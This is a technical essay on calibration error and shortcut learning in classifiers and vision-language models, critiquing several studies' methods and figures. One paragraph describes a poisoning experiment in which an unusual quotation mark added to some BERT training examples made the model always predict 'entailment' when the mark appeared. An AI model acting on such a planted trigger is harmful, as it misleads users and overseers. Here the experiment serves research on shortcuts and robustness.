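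## Low calibration error in models that rely on cues

A model that relies on a shortcut cue can still have an ECE near zero on ordinary test data, as in examples A and B, because the cue predicts the label in that data as well as it did in training.

In 2024, Bihani and Rayz made the stronger claim that language models that look better calibrated tend to rely more on shortcuts. They called this the reliability paradox. They fine-tuned five models (BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, DeBERTa and BART) on eight text datasets, which covered film-review sentiment (SST-2), grammatical acceptability, question type (TREC), news topic (AG News), and emotion, hate speech, irony and sentiment in tweets. For each model and dataset, they compared the ECE with the share of "shortcut-cued" predictions.

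The paper's clearest case is BERT on AG News, where 97.2% of predictions were shortcut-cued and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.01. The other four models had the same ECE on AG News, with shortcut rates of 92% to 97%. Whether this combination is a paradox depends on the method used to identify shortcuts.

### Integrated gradients on one sentence

The detector comes from *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021). It flags a prediction when a word that influenced the model is also strongly associated with the predicted label in the training data. In Bihani and Rayz's example, "This is awesome!", it flags "awesome" and the exclamation mark.

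Integrated gradients measures the influence of each word. A language model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers. The method works as follows:

1. Start from a blank baseline in which every embedding is zero.
2. Move from the baseline to the real sentence in small equal steps (Du and colleagues used 50).
3. At each step, compute the gradient, which is how fast the probability of the label changes as each embedding changes.
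4. Average the gradients over the steps and multiply them by the embeddings.
5. Reduce the result for each token to one number, and keep the three tokens with the largest numbers.

Suppose the log odds of "positive" are the sum of 3.0 from "awesome", 0.8 from "!", 0.2 from "is" and nothing from "This". The probability is then 0.982 for the full sentence and 0.5 for the baseline. Integrated gradients divides the rise of 0.482 among the tokens in proportion to their contributions, so "awesome" gets 0.36, "!" gets 0.10 and "is" gets 0.02.

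The small steps matter because small changes barely affect the probability once it is close to 1. Using only the gradient at the full sentence would give "awesome" a score of just 0.05.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, which Du and colleagues reduce to one by taking the length of the vector. The length is never negative, so a word that counted against the prediction can also rank among the top three.

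### Local mutual information on the same sentence

Local mutual information (LMI) measures the association between a word *w* and a label *y* without looking at the model:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

The first factor is how often the word occurs with the label. The second is how much more likely the label becomes when the word is present. In this invented example, the training reviews contain 100,000 words, half of them in positive reviews:

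| Token | Influence on the model | Occurrences | In positive reviews | LMI with "positive" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| awesome | 0.36 | 40 | 38 | 0.00024 |
| ! | 0.10 | 1,000 | 650 | 0.00171 |
| is | 0.02 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| This | 0 | 1,500 | 750 | 0 |

Because the exclamation mark is so common, it scores seven times as high as "awesome", even though it is a much weaker sign of a positive review.

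For each label, the detector ranks all words by LMI, and the top 5% form the head. If "awesome" and "!" are both in the head for "positive", the prediction is shortcut-cued. One match among the three most influential tokens appears to be enough, since the example sentence has only two.

### Evidence or shortcut?

The detector flags both "awesome" and "!", but "awesome" is a good reason to call a review positive. Bihani and Rayz distinguish such cases by calling a prediction grammar-cued if its flagged tokens are all function words or punctuation, and lexicon-cued if at least one is a content word. On AG News, the dataset with the most striking numbers, most flagged predictions were lexicon-cued. Typical flagged words for the "World" category were "President" and "Minister", which Bihani and Rayz concede can be genuine cues.

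The problem comes from applying the detector to new tasks. Du and colleagues built it for natural language inference and fact-checking, where the label depends on how two texts relate. In those tasks, the head consists largely of stop words, negations, punctuation and numbers, which provide little information about whether one sentence follows from another. In topic and sentiment classification, however, the label often depends largely on the meaning of individual words.

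Researchers disagree about whether such words should count as shortcuts. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in complex language tasks every simple correlation between a feature and the label is spurious. On that view, even "awesome" should not determine the label by itself, since its meaning depends on the rest of the sentence. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) questions whether all such correlations have the same status, and *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that the label depends on from those it doesn't. This last distinction is the useful one for a calibration test, because deleting "!" should not change the correct label, while deleting "awesome" leaves a sentence with no clear label.

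Du and colleagues also had evidence besides the detector's output. Their BERT model was right on 84.2% of ordinary inference examples but only 52.2% of HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose models that rely on shared words and phrases. They also trained a model after adding an unusual quotation mark to a tenth of the training examples labelled "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first). When they added the mark to every example in a harder test set, the model always predicted "entailment". Its accuracy on ordinary examples without the mark was 82.0%, compared with 82.4% for a model trained without it. Bihani and Rayz show misclassified examples that contain flagged words, but they neither remove a cue nor test the models where the cue fails.

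The shortcut rate also needs a baseline. Bihani and Rayz describe rates above 50% as more than chance, but the rate expected by chance depends on how much of the text consists of words in the head. The head contains 5% of the distinct words, and because LMI tends to rank frequent words higher, these can make up a much larger share of the text. If they made up 40% of the tokens, three tokens picked at random would include at least one of them 78% of the time.

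### Comparisons between tasks and models

Bihani and Rayz found shortcut rates above 90% on both AG News and hate speech, but the ECE was 0.01 on AG News and 0.36 to 0.48 on hate speech. They conclude that shortcuts lead to correct predictions on AG News and wrong ones on hate speech, and that ECE reflects only this difference in correctness. The comparison is a fair illustration of why ECE doesn't measure reliance, but it isn't evidence that low ECE goes with more reliance, because the shortcut rates are about the same.

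The tasks also differ in difficulty. The published figures imply F1 scores of about 94 on AG News and 62 on hate speech. A model that makes few errors can be only slightly overconfident on average, whichever words it relies on.

Their evidence for the stronger claim is mainly a "shortcut trade-off" score, the F1 score divided by the shortcut rate. Models with lower ECE tended to have lower trade-off scores, which they interpret as heavier reliance on shortcuts. But the trade-off score also falls when a model is worse at the task. On irony, RoBERTa scores 0.40 and DeBERTa 0.75, although RoBERTa has slightly fewer shortcut-cued predictions (83.8% against 86.1%). The scores differ because RoBERTa's implied F1 is 34, compared with 65 for DeBERTa. RoBERTa's lower ECE, 0.14 against 0.35, may just reflect the low confidence of a model that had hardly learned the task.

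The comparison between models also varies more across tasks than their summary suggests. They describe BERT and RoBERTa as better calibrated but more reliant on shortcuts than BART and DeBERTa. On question types and tweet emotions, however, BART and DeBERTa are better calibrated, with ECEs of 0.02 to 0.04 against 0.09 to 0.39 for BERT and RoBERTa. BERT and RoBERTa are better calibrated mainly on the four two-class tasks, and the figures for at least one of those tasks are doubtful.

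### Checking the calibration error on SST-2

BART's ECE on SST-2 looked implausible in the section on measuring calibration error, and the other four models have the same problem. Multiplying each model's published trade-off score by its published shortcut rate gives its F1 score, which should be close to its accuracy because the dataset has roughly equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. This check is not part of Bihani and Rayz's analysis.

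Underconfidence alone can produce an ECE of at most the accuracy minus 0.5, and all five models exceed this limit:

| Model | Implied F1 | Reported ECE | ECE if every confidence were 0.5 | Mean confidence implied by a mix-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALBERT | 90.1 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| BART | 93.9 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| BERT | 91.5 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| DeBERTa | 95.0 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
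| RoBERTa | 93.8 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

The calibration error could exceed the limit only in the unusual case where most predictions are near 0.5 and a group of very confident ones is much less accurate than the rest. A mistake in the calculation is more likely. It may have compared accuracy with the probability of "positive" even for sentences that the model called negative.

The last column shows what follows from that assumption. Let *a* be the accuracy and *c* the mean confidence, with *c* at least as large as *a*, and suppose the model calls half the sentences negative. For sentences it calls positive, the gap is *c* − *a*, as it should be. For those it calls negative, the probability of "positive" averages 1 − *c*, so the gap is *a* − (1 − *c*). The average of the two is

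$$\tfrac12(c-a) + \tfrac12(a+c-1) = c - \tfrac12$$

An ECE of 0.45 would then imply that BART's mean confidence was 0.95, only 0.01 above its accuracy. For all five models, the real overconfidence would be between 0.01 and 0.04.

Those values fit other studies much better. Kim, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, report an accuracy of 94.4% and an ECE of 0.041 for RoBERTa on SST-2, and 91.3% and 0.052 for BERT. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, also found both models calibrated on test data similar to their training data, though on other tasks. Only the code or the individual probabilities could confirm the mix-up.

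This mistake, if it happened, would explain two of the paper's findings. The first is that fine-tuning made calibration worse on SST-2, as Bihani and Rayz report. Before fine-tuning, a model's probabilities and accuracy would both be near 0.5, so the mistaken ECE would be close to 0. It would then rise as the model learned the task and became confident. The second finding is the paradox that more accurate models look less calibrated and have better trade-off scores. The mistake would give the most confident models the highest ECE, and on SST-2 the ECEs do rise with the F1 scores. The AG News result doesn't depend on this mistake, because that task has more than two classes.

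Researchers can easily compute calibration error from the wrong number. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited language models that return a field named "confidence" along with probabilities for a fixed list of options. In a hospital triage example, the model gave its chosen option a probability of 0.896, but the confidence field contained 0.632. For most of the models, the field measures how concentrated the whole distribution is, so comparing it with accuracy would give the wrong calibration error.

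### Language models trained to forget

In *Calibration vs Decision Making*, a paper from the student research workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Shukla and Modi (2026) applied the same detector to machine unlearning. Unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. No model can know the answers before training on them, so researchers can control what a model learns and forgets.

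The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on all the authors, then used four algorithms to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. One algorithm, gradient ascent, trains the model to do worse on the data it should forget. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the original model on only the remaining authors. Each test question had four answers in random order, and the model's confidence was the probability of the answer it chose. The detector checked for matches between the ten most influential tokens and the top 5% by LMI.

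These are the results on the questions that the model should still be able to answer, with 10% of the data forgotten:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Shortcut-cued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.266 | 0.516 | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuned on all authors | 0.694 | 0.039 | 85.0% |
| Fine-tuned on remaining authors only | 0.639 | 0.038 | 90.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.235 | 0.209 | 92.5% |
| Gradient difference | 0.476 | 0.133 | 92.5% |
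| Negative preference optimisation | 0.527 | 0.101 | 92.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.483 | 0.052 | 92.5% |

Shukla and Modi conclude that models can stay well calibrated after unlearning while relying more on words that correlate with the label. Direct preference optimisation fits this description best. The other three models have a clearly higher ECE than before unlearning, and gradient ascent leaves the model no better than guessing. After unlearning only 1% of the data, the models' ECE stayed at about 0.03, but their shortcut rate also hardly changed, rising from 85.0% to at most 87.5%.

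The rise at 10%, from 85.0% to 92.5%, is also small. Every shortcut rate in the paper is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests that each comes from a sample of 40 questions. The rise would then be three questions. If only those three changed, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.25. The model that never saw the forgotten authors has a rate of 90.0%, so much of the rise may not be due to unlearning.

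The results for the model before fine-tuning cast more doubt on the detector. That model had never seen the fictitious authors and answered at chance level, yet the detector counted 80% of its predictions as shortcut-cued. A high rate is easy to reach with ten influential tokens per question, because even if only 16% of the tokens belonged to the head, ten random ones would include a head token 82% of the time. Shukla and Modi therefore use the rate to compare models, not as an absolute measure of reliance.

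It is also unclear what the flagged words could predict. In one example, the model correctly answered a question about how an author's family background influenced his writing on parenting, and the detector flagged "does" and "about". If the labels are the answer letters, as the paper's description suggests, no word has a stable link to any label because the answers are in random order. A high LMI would then reflect a word's frequency and accidental imbalances in the data. The limitations Shukla and Modi list include the approximate shortcut detection, the use of a single model, and the lack of any test on shifted data.

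### Removing the flagged words

The direct way to settle these cases is to take the flagged words out and measure again:

1. Freeze the model and its temperature, and flag the influential words with the detector.
2. Have people label the texts without the flagged words. Where the correct label changes or becomes unclear, treat the words as evidence and set those texts aside.
3. Delete the flagged words from the remaining texts, or rewrite the texts as Ravuru and Srivastava did. In a control copy, delete equally many unflagged words of similar frequency.
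4. Compare accuracy, mean confidence and ECE across the versions, as well as the change in log odds for each text.
5. Repeat the calibration test on texts that contain the flagged words equally often under every label.

The fifth step is necessary because a model that relied on the words may stay calibrated after they are removed, as in example B. In the invented example, deleting "!" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.982 to 0.961, while deleting "awesome" lowers it to 0.731. The detector flags both tokens, but the model barely uses "!", which is the shortcut.

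No published study appears to have done this with the words the detector flags, but Delaunay covers parts of it separately. It deletes influential words to see whether the probabilities change, and it measures calibration where a shortcut fails. On HANS, the models with at least 4 billion parameters had ECEs between 0.030 and 0.087, compared with 0.144 for an ordinary language model scored by the probability of its first answer token. A low ECE on HANS is better evidence against reliance on shared words than a low ECE on ordinary data, though it doesn't rule out other cues.

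Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, come closest to the full experiment. They start with a known cue, such as gender in biographies labeled by occupation. A second language model rewrites each text once for every value of the cue, and they average the classifier's predictions over the rewrites. They tested this on two text classification benchmarks with six language models. The variant that chooses the averaging weights automatically often came close to models fine-tuned on data in which the cue was balanced.

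Their theory also shows how removing a cue can raise the calibration error. They prove that averaging with fixed weights preserves the best ranking possible without the cue but generally gives the wrong probabilities, as equal weights did for the bird pasted onto water and land. On data like the training data, an ideal classifier relies on the cue and has an ECE of 0, while its averaged version ignores the cue and is miscalibrated.

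## Removing the genuine evidence and leaving the cue

We can also hide the duck and leave the lake. If the classifier still gives "waterbird" a high probability, the lake alone is enough for that prediction. The classifier's confidence should fall to the level the remaining evidence justifies, which is often well above 0.5.

When we hide the bird, the correct label is still the type of bird that was in the photograph. As calculated earlier for the Waterbirds training data, the justified confidence is 0.85 for "waterbird" when only water is visible and 0.98 for "landbird" when only land is visible. With nothing visible, it is the base rate, 0.77 for "landbird". A confidence of 0.98 for an empty forest is calibrated for photographs like the training images, but too high for the test images, where the background is uninformative.

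### What the reverse test adds

Hiding the cue shows whether a prediction needs it, while hiding the core feature shows whether the cue alone is enough. The two tests can lead to different conclusions when either feature is enough for the prediction. Suppose a network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 whenever it detects a waterbird, water or both. If the image shows a duck on a lake, hiding the lake leaves the probability at 0.95, so cue removal shows no reliance on the water. Hiding the duck also leaves it at 0.95, although the training data justify only 0.85 for an empty lake.

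The reverse test also works when nobody knows what the cue is, because it requires locating only the genuine evidence. A chest X-ray may contain dozens of potential cues, most of them unlabelled, but a radiologist can outline the lungs so that they can be masked.

However, the test can't show how much a classifier uses the cue when the core feature is visible. A network might use the background only when there is no bird, in which case it would give an empty lake a confidence of 0.85 without using the lake in ordinary photographs. Checking for this requires changing the background while the bird is visible.

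### Why high confidence does not prove a shortcut

Some of the genuine evidence may remain in the image. A duck's reflection stays in the water after we hide the duck, and an enlarged heart lies between the lungs, so hiding the lungs leaves much of it visible.

A mask's outline can also reveal what it covers, as with the chest drain, and even a rectangular mask shows the object's size and position. Using a mask of the same size on every image removes the size information but hides more of the background.

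Class frequencies alone can produce high confidence. In the X-ray collection where 3.1% of training images show a collapsed lung, a classifier with no image should predict "no collapsed lung" with a confidence of 0.97. It is therefore better to compare the predicted probability of the disease with its base rate. The mask itself may also shift the prediction, through missingness bias.

### Confident predictions from fragments

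Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) described an early version of this test for text in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the least important word as long as the model's prediction stays the same. Often the one or two words that remained made no sense to people, but the model was still confident.

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Networks made confident predictions with 95% of an image masked, leaving about 50 of its 1,024 pixels, and people could not recognise anything in those pixels. On ImageNet, border pixels were enough to train and test a classifier.

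Both methods search for a fragment that preserves the prediction, so they show that such a fragment exists, but not that the network depends on it when the whole input is available. A mask chosen in advance avoids this selection. The image paper also points out that these fragments contain valid statistical patterns, which are enough for high accuracy on the benchmark's test set. The networks' confidence may therefore have been justified on that benchmark, even though the patterns might not hold elsewhere.

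### Chest X-rays without lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, applied fixed masks to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. They made five versions of the images:

- the full image
- everything except the lungs, with the mask following the lungs' outline
- everything except a rectangle around the lungs
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the rectangle around the lungs

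They trained a standard image network on each version and tested it on all five, giving 25 combinations of training and test masks. The task was to detect five conditions: an enlarged heart, pneumonia, a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis), air around the lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lung (effusion).

When training and test images had the same mask, every version worked fairly well, with AUROCs for effusion ranging from 0.85 to 0.93. Even with the whole rectangle around the lungs hidden, the AUROC for pneumonia was 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so these three variables don't fully explain the 0.74.

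For all five conditions, the networks trained on full images ranked patients better when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible. With the lungs cut out along their outline, the AUROC for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia was near or below 0.5.

Networks trained on the lungs alone did well on the same kind of image, so the lungs do contain evidence. The networks trained on full images either hadn't learned to use that evidence or couldn't use it when the surroundings were missing. Hiding the lungs leaves a much more ordinary-looking X-ray than hiding everything else, so the two tests also differ in how unfamiliar the images are.

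Some genuine evidence also remained outside the lungs, since the heart was often visible and fluid around a lung can lie beyond the mask's edge. When Sourget and colleagues widened the visible area around the lungs, performance approached that on full images, which suggests that the networks used features near the lungs' edges. The pneumonia result is harder to explain this way because pneumonia affects the lungs themselves. As the researchers enlarged the mask over the lungs, the AUROC for pneumonia stayed above chance until nothing was visible.

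They also took the networks trained on images without the lungs and tested them on full images from another collection. The AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.63, as we would expect if the networks had learned cues specific to PadChest. But the networks trained on full images also did much worse there, at 0.56 to 0.72, so the change of collection accounts for part of the drop.

### Eye photographs and the size of the mask

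Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment on Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 eye photographs labelled for glaucoma. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. With the same mask in training and testing, the results looked much as they should:

| Visible | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Full image | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, along its outline | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
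| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

However, the networks could have been using the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. To check this, the researchers enlarged the masks for one diagnosis at a time. When they enlarged the visible disc area in the glaucoma images, the network trained on discs alone reached an AUROC of 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried, so the size of the opening had a very large effect on its predictions. A test can therefore look reassuring because the network depends on the right region, even though the network uses the wrong feature of that region.

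The researchers also compared the network's internal features before and after masking. In the eye photographs, hiding the disc hardly changed the features (a similarity of 0.97), while hiding everything else changed them much more (0.69). The AUROCs did not follow this pattern. Two versions of an image that share most of their pixels tend to have similar features, whether or not the missing part matters for the diagnosis, so comparing features can't replace measuring the network's output.

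### The radiology resident

A radiology resident with five years of experience examined 75 of the chest X-rays, three for each combination of condition and mask. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible with the lungs removed.

This supports the suspicion that the networks used something a doctor would not, but the comparison is uneven. The networks had trained on tens of thousands of X-rays from this collection, some of them with the lungs removed, while the resident had practiced on ten images. The resident also had to decide which conditions were present, whereas the networks only had to rank patients for the AUROC. The resident struggled with full X-rays too, partly because they didn't know the direction of the X-ray, so the mask doesn't fully explain the low score without lungs.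 The result is good evidence that little obvious diagnostic information remained, but a network may detect genuine signs that a doctor misses.

### Was the confidence justified?

Because the AUROC measures only ranking, *Mask of Truth* can't show whether its networks were confident without the lungs or whether they should have been. Sourget and colleagues say themselves that an evaluation should also consider calibration. Their images and networks would be enough for most of the following measurement:

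1. Freeze a network trained on full images, along with its temperature. Record its probability of each disease on the X-rays without lungs.
2. Compare those probabilities with the original diagnoses in a reliability diagram.
3. Train a second network on X-rays without lungs and calibrate it on held-out images of the same kind. Its Brier score shows how much predictive information it could find in what remains.
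4. Repeat the second step at another hospital, after correcting for differences in disease rates, or on images where a suspected cue is independent of the disease.

The second network gives only a lower bound on the available information, since a better network might find more. The fourth step is necessary because a model can be well calibrated at the original hospital whether it uses genuine evidence or a cue that is reliable there.

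| Without the lungs, original hospital | Without the lungs, other hospital | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities close to the base rate | Close to that hospital's base rate after correction | The network finds little evidence outside the lungs |
| Informative and calibrated | Still calibrated | Genuine evidence remains, or the same cue works in both hospitals |
| Informative and calibrated | Miscalibrated | The network uses a cue whose reliability differs, or the images differ in some other way |
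| Overconfident | Overconfident | The network doesn't allow for the missing lungs, or the mask shifts its predictions |

### Questions about missing images

A vision-language model receives an image and text, such as a question, and writes an answer. The image should usually determine the answer, but the wording of the question or the answer options may give it away. Withholding the image therefore creates a cue-only condition, in which the text is the possible shortcut. Some of that text can still be genuine evidence, such as a patient's medical history.

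In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on six visual benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy, though that ratio includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions with four answer options, GPT-5.1 answered 48% of questions correctly without the images and 76% with them. It kept 63% of its accuracy, but only 45% of its advantage over random guessing.

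They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. It outperformed the much larger vision-language models and the average radiologist on held-out questions. Like the networks trained without lungs, its performance shows how much predictive information remains, so confidence should not fall to zero. For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, an average confidence of 0.48 without the images would be justified.

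Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images they had not supplied, and counted how often a model described the missing image without expressing any doubt. On average, the models did so more than 60% of the time. The researchers did not measure confidence as a number, either from token probabilities or by asking the models to state it. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 57% to 75% for 14 models, in a test that included unrelated and blank images. These rates measure how often a model answers when it should object, so we can't compare them with accuracy to obtain a calibration error.

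When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. A test in which the model is told that the image is missing may therefore measure a different behaviour from one in which an upload fails silently.

Their method for cleaning a benchmark removes every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image. This left 23% to 26% of the questions. The remaining set is useful for comparing those models with the images present, but not for testing whether their confidence without images is calibrated. By design, the models answered every remaining question incorrectly without the image, so any confidence would look excessive. The method also removes many questions because of lucky guesses. On four-option questions, three models guessing independently would eliminate 58% of the set.

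### Token probabilities without the image

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, directly measured the calibration of the vision-language model LLaVA. They asked it 4,500 questions about photographs and took its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the answer choices. They then replaced each photograph with a detailed written description, and finally with a new image generated from that description.

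| Input with the question | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original photograph | 0.883 | 0.088 | 0.97 |
| Written description | 0.723 | 0.254 | 0.98 |
| Regenerated image | 0.844 | 0.149 | 0.99 |

The last column, which is not from the paper, adds the ECE to the accuracy. This sum equals the mean confidence if the model was overconfident at every confidence level. On that assumption, LLaVA's mean confidence hardly changed. Replacing the photograph with text lowered its accuracy by 0.160 and raised its ECE by 0.166, so almost all of the rise in calibration error came from additional mistakes.

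The regenerated image can't contain details of the original photograph that were missing from the description, but it restored 12 of the 16 percentage points of lost accuracy. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from LLaVA using text less well than images, rather than from information missing from the description. The remaining four points could reflect missing details or mistakes by the image generator.

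This reasoning has two weaknesses. The generator may have correctly guessed typical details that the description left out. The description also made the prompt longer, and Kim and Kang's experiments on fixed answers showed that the text before an answer can greatly change the answer's token probability. The implied confidence did not fall, so the partial recovery in ECE came mostly from higher accuracy.

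Other results in the study support the idea that missing information isn't the only problem. On school and academic questions that never had an image, LLaVA had an accuracy of 40% and an ECE of 0.420, while Vicuna, the language model it was built from, had an accuracy of 54% and an ECE of 0.201. Neither model lacked any information, so training on images must have made LLaVA worse at these questions. The difference was much smaller for a newer pair of models, with an ECE of 0.034 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.078 for its vision-language version.

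When Kim and colleagues removed the images from 2,017 science questions, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 48.6% and its ECE rose from 0.305 to 0.377. The implied mean confidence was 0.85 with the images and 0.86 without them. Here too, the model's confidence did not fall when the evidence was removed, though few of its correct answers depended on the images.

The researchers then trained a module that turns the text into a substitute for the missing image features. It lowered the ECE on the science questions without images to 0.094. But it also raised accuracy to 56.8%, higher than with the real images, so it must do more than fill in what is missing. They had trained it on 2,000 text-only multiple-choice questions with the correct answers, so some of the gain may come from practice with that format. Blank images and random features didn't produce the same improvement on text-only questions.

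Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, gradually added noise to the important part of each image. Accuracy fell sharply while mean confidence stayed almost the same. They measured confidence by averaging the negative log probabilities of the most likely tokens at every step of the response, which mainly shows how decisively the model chose its words. Much of a response consists of ordinary phrases that don't depend on the image, and these could keep the average stable even if the model became less sure of its answer. The probability of the final answer would be a better test.

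### Stated confidence without the image

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, instead studied verbalised (stated) confidence. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B to give separate confidences for its visual perception and its reasoning, and combined the two with a harmonic mean. A low value for either one keeps the combined confidence low. For example, 0.2 for perception and 0.9 for reasoning give 0.33.

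To test the method, they removed the images from DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, and kept the text. They compared the original model, their version, and a model trained with an earlier method, RLCR, that rewards accurate overall confidence:

| Model | Stated confidence with image | Without image | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.926 | 0.698 | 0.228 |
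| RLCR | 0.937 | 0.532 | 0.405 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 | 0.616 |

Xiao and colleagues call the problems without images unanswerable and treat the largest difference as the best result, which is reasonable if the text gives no help. However, a model's confidence should match the share of problems it can still answer correctly, and they don't report this accuracy. Their model's confidence of 0.218 would be about right if it could solve 20% of the problems from the text alone, but much too low if it could solve half of them.

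The training reward also doesn't distinguish reliance on genuine evidence from reliance on shortcut cues. It favours high visual confidence when hiding 80% of an image's patches greatly changes the token probabilities of the model's description and the model chooses the words of that description decisively. This teaches the model to base its stated confidence on its sensitivity to the image, but a model that relied on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray would also be sensitive to the image.

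### Stated confidence and the reasoning before it

A model may write out its reasoning and then state a high confidence without using that reasoning to judge the answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, September 2026) tested this by changing or hiding the reasoning while keeping the image. The model was asked to state its confidence from 0 to 10. For most tests, stated confidence was measured as the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities.

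They first replaced the model's description of the image with another version. In about 40% of cases, the distribution over confidence scores hardly changed in the original Qwen3-VL-4B. In the version trained with VL-Calibration, the share was 82% to 90%. ("Hardly changed" means a Jensen–Shannon divergence of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.)

Next, they hid parts of the model's reasoning from it. Its confidence fell slightly as they hid up to 75% of the reasoning, then rose when they hid all of it. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the original model was 0.043 more confident with its reasoning than without it. After VL-Calibration training, it was 0.012 less confident with its reasoning, although the training had reduced its expected calibration error from 0.432 to 0.116.

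The rise may partly be an artefact, because a model that suddenly can't read any of its reasoning is in an unfamiliar situation, like an image classifier facing a large black patch. There is also a harmless explanation for the small differences, which is that a model could still judge from the image and the question how likely it was to be right.

Yang and colleagues compared confidence in correct text with confidence in text containing a single inserted error in the description, the reasoning or the answer. Averaged over the three, confidence was only 0.059 higher for the correct text in the original model and 0.053 higher after VL-Calibration. These small differences are harder to explain away, because a wrong answer deserves much less confidence than the right one, however informative the image is. It is less clear how much an error in the reasoning should lower confidence, since the final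 answer can still be correct.

The models' confidence also responded little to their own expressions of doubt. The researchers measured confidence just before phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" and again after the sentence that followed. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the VL-Calibration version, and it didn't fall consistently in either. A doubt that leads to a successful correction needn't lower confidence, so the lack of a consistent fall is weaker evidence than the small response to wrong answers.

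Together, the two studies suggest that VL-Calibration's stated confidence depends on the image but only weakly on what the model writes about it. The confidence could come directly from the image's content or depend mainly on whether an image is present, and removing the image can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Testing with the wrong image

An unrelated image can separate the two. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (October 2026) tested models on 1,000 questions, showing each with its correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from a different field. They measured whether the models declined to answer or pointed out the problem, but not token probabilities or stated confidence.

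They also give a reason why models answer without evidence. Ordinary training never includes a missing or mismatched image, so it doesn't penalise an answer in that situation. It may not even penalise ignoring the image very much. If *A* is the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image, the best possible model that ignores images has a higher log loss than the best model that uses them by

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q,V) = I(A;V \mid Q)$$

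Here *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and *I* is the information that the image adds once the question is known. With two equally common answers, an image that determines the answer reduces the loss by 0.69 if the text doesn't help. If the text alone gives the right answer 95% of the time, the image reduces the loss by only 0.20.

Ahmed and colleagues then trained models to decline to answer when the image was blank or wrong. Before training, the models answered 45% to 88% of these questions as if the evidence were there. Training reduced this to between 3% and 18%. Failures on blank images disappeared, and those that remained were mainly on wrong images from the same field. A model can therefore pass a blank-image test by recognising blankness, without checking whether the image supports the answer. The training also made the models refuse some valid questions, at rates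 of 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of one model.

A confidence test could use the same four versions of each question, with the prompt unchanged. It should record the probability of the answer and the stated confidence separately, then compare each with accuracy in every version. The wrong images need careful selection because swapping an image can change the correct answer. If we replace one patient's X-ray with another's and ask whether there is a fracture, the question still makes sense, but the correct answer may be different. Scoring the model against the first patient's answer would then count a correct reading of the new image as an overconfident mistake.
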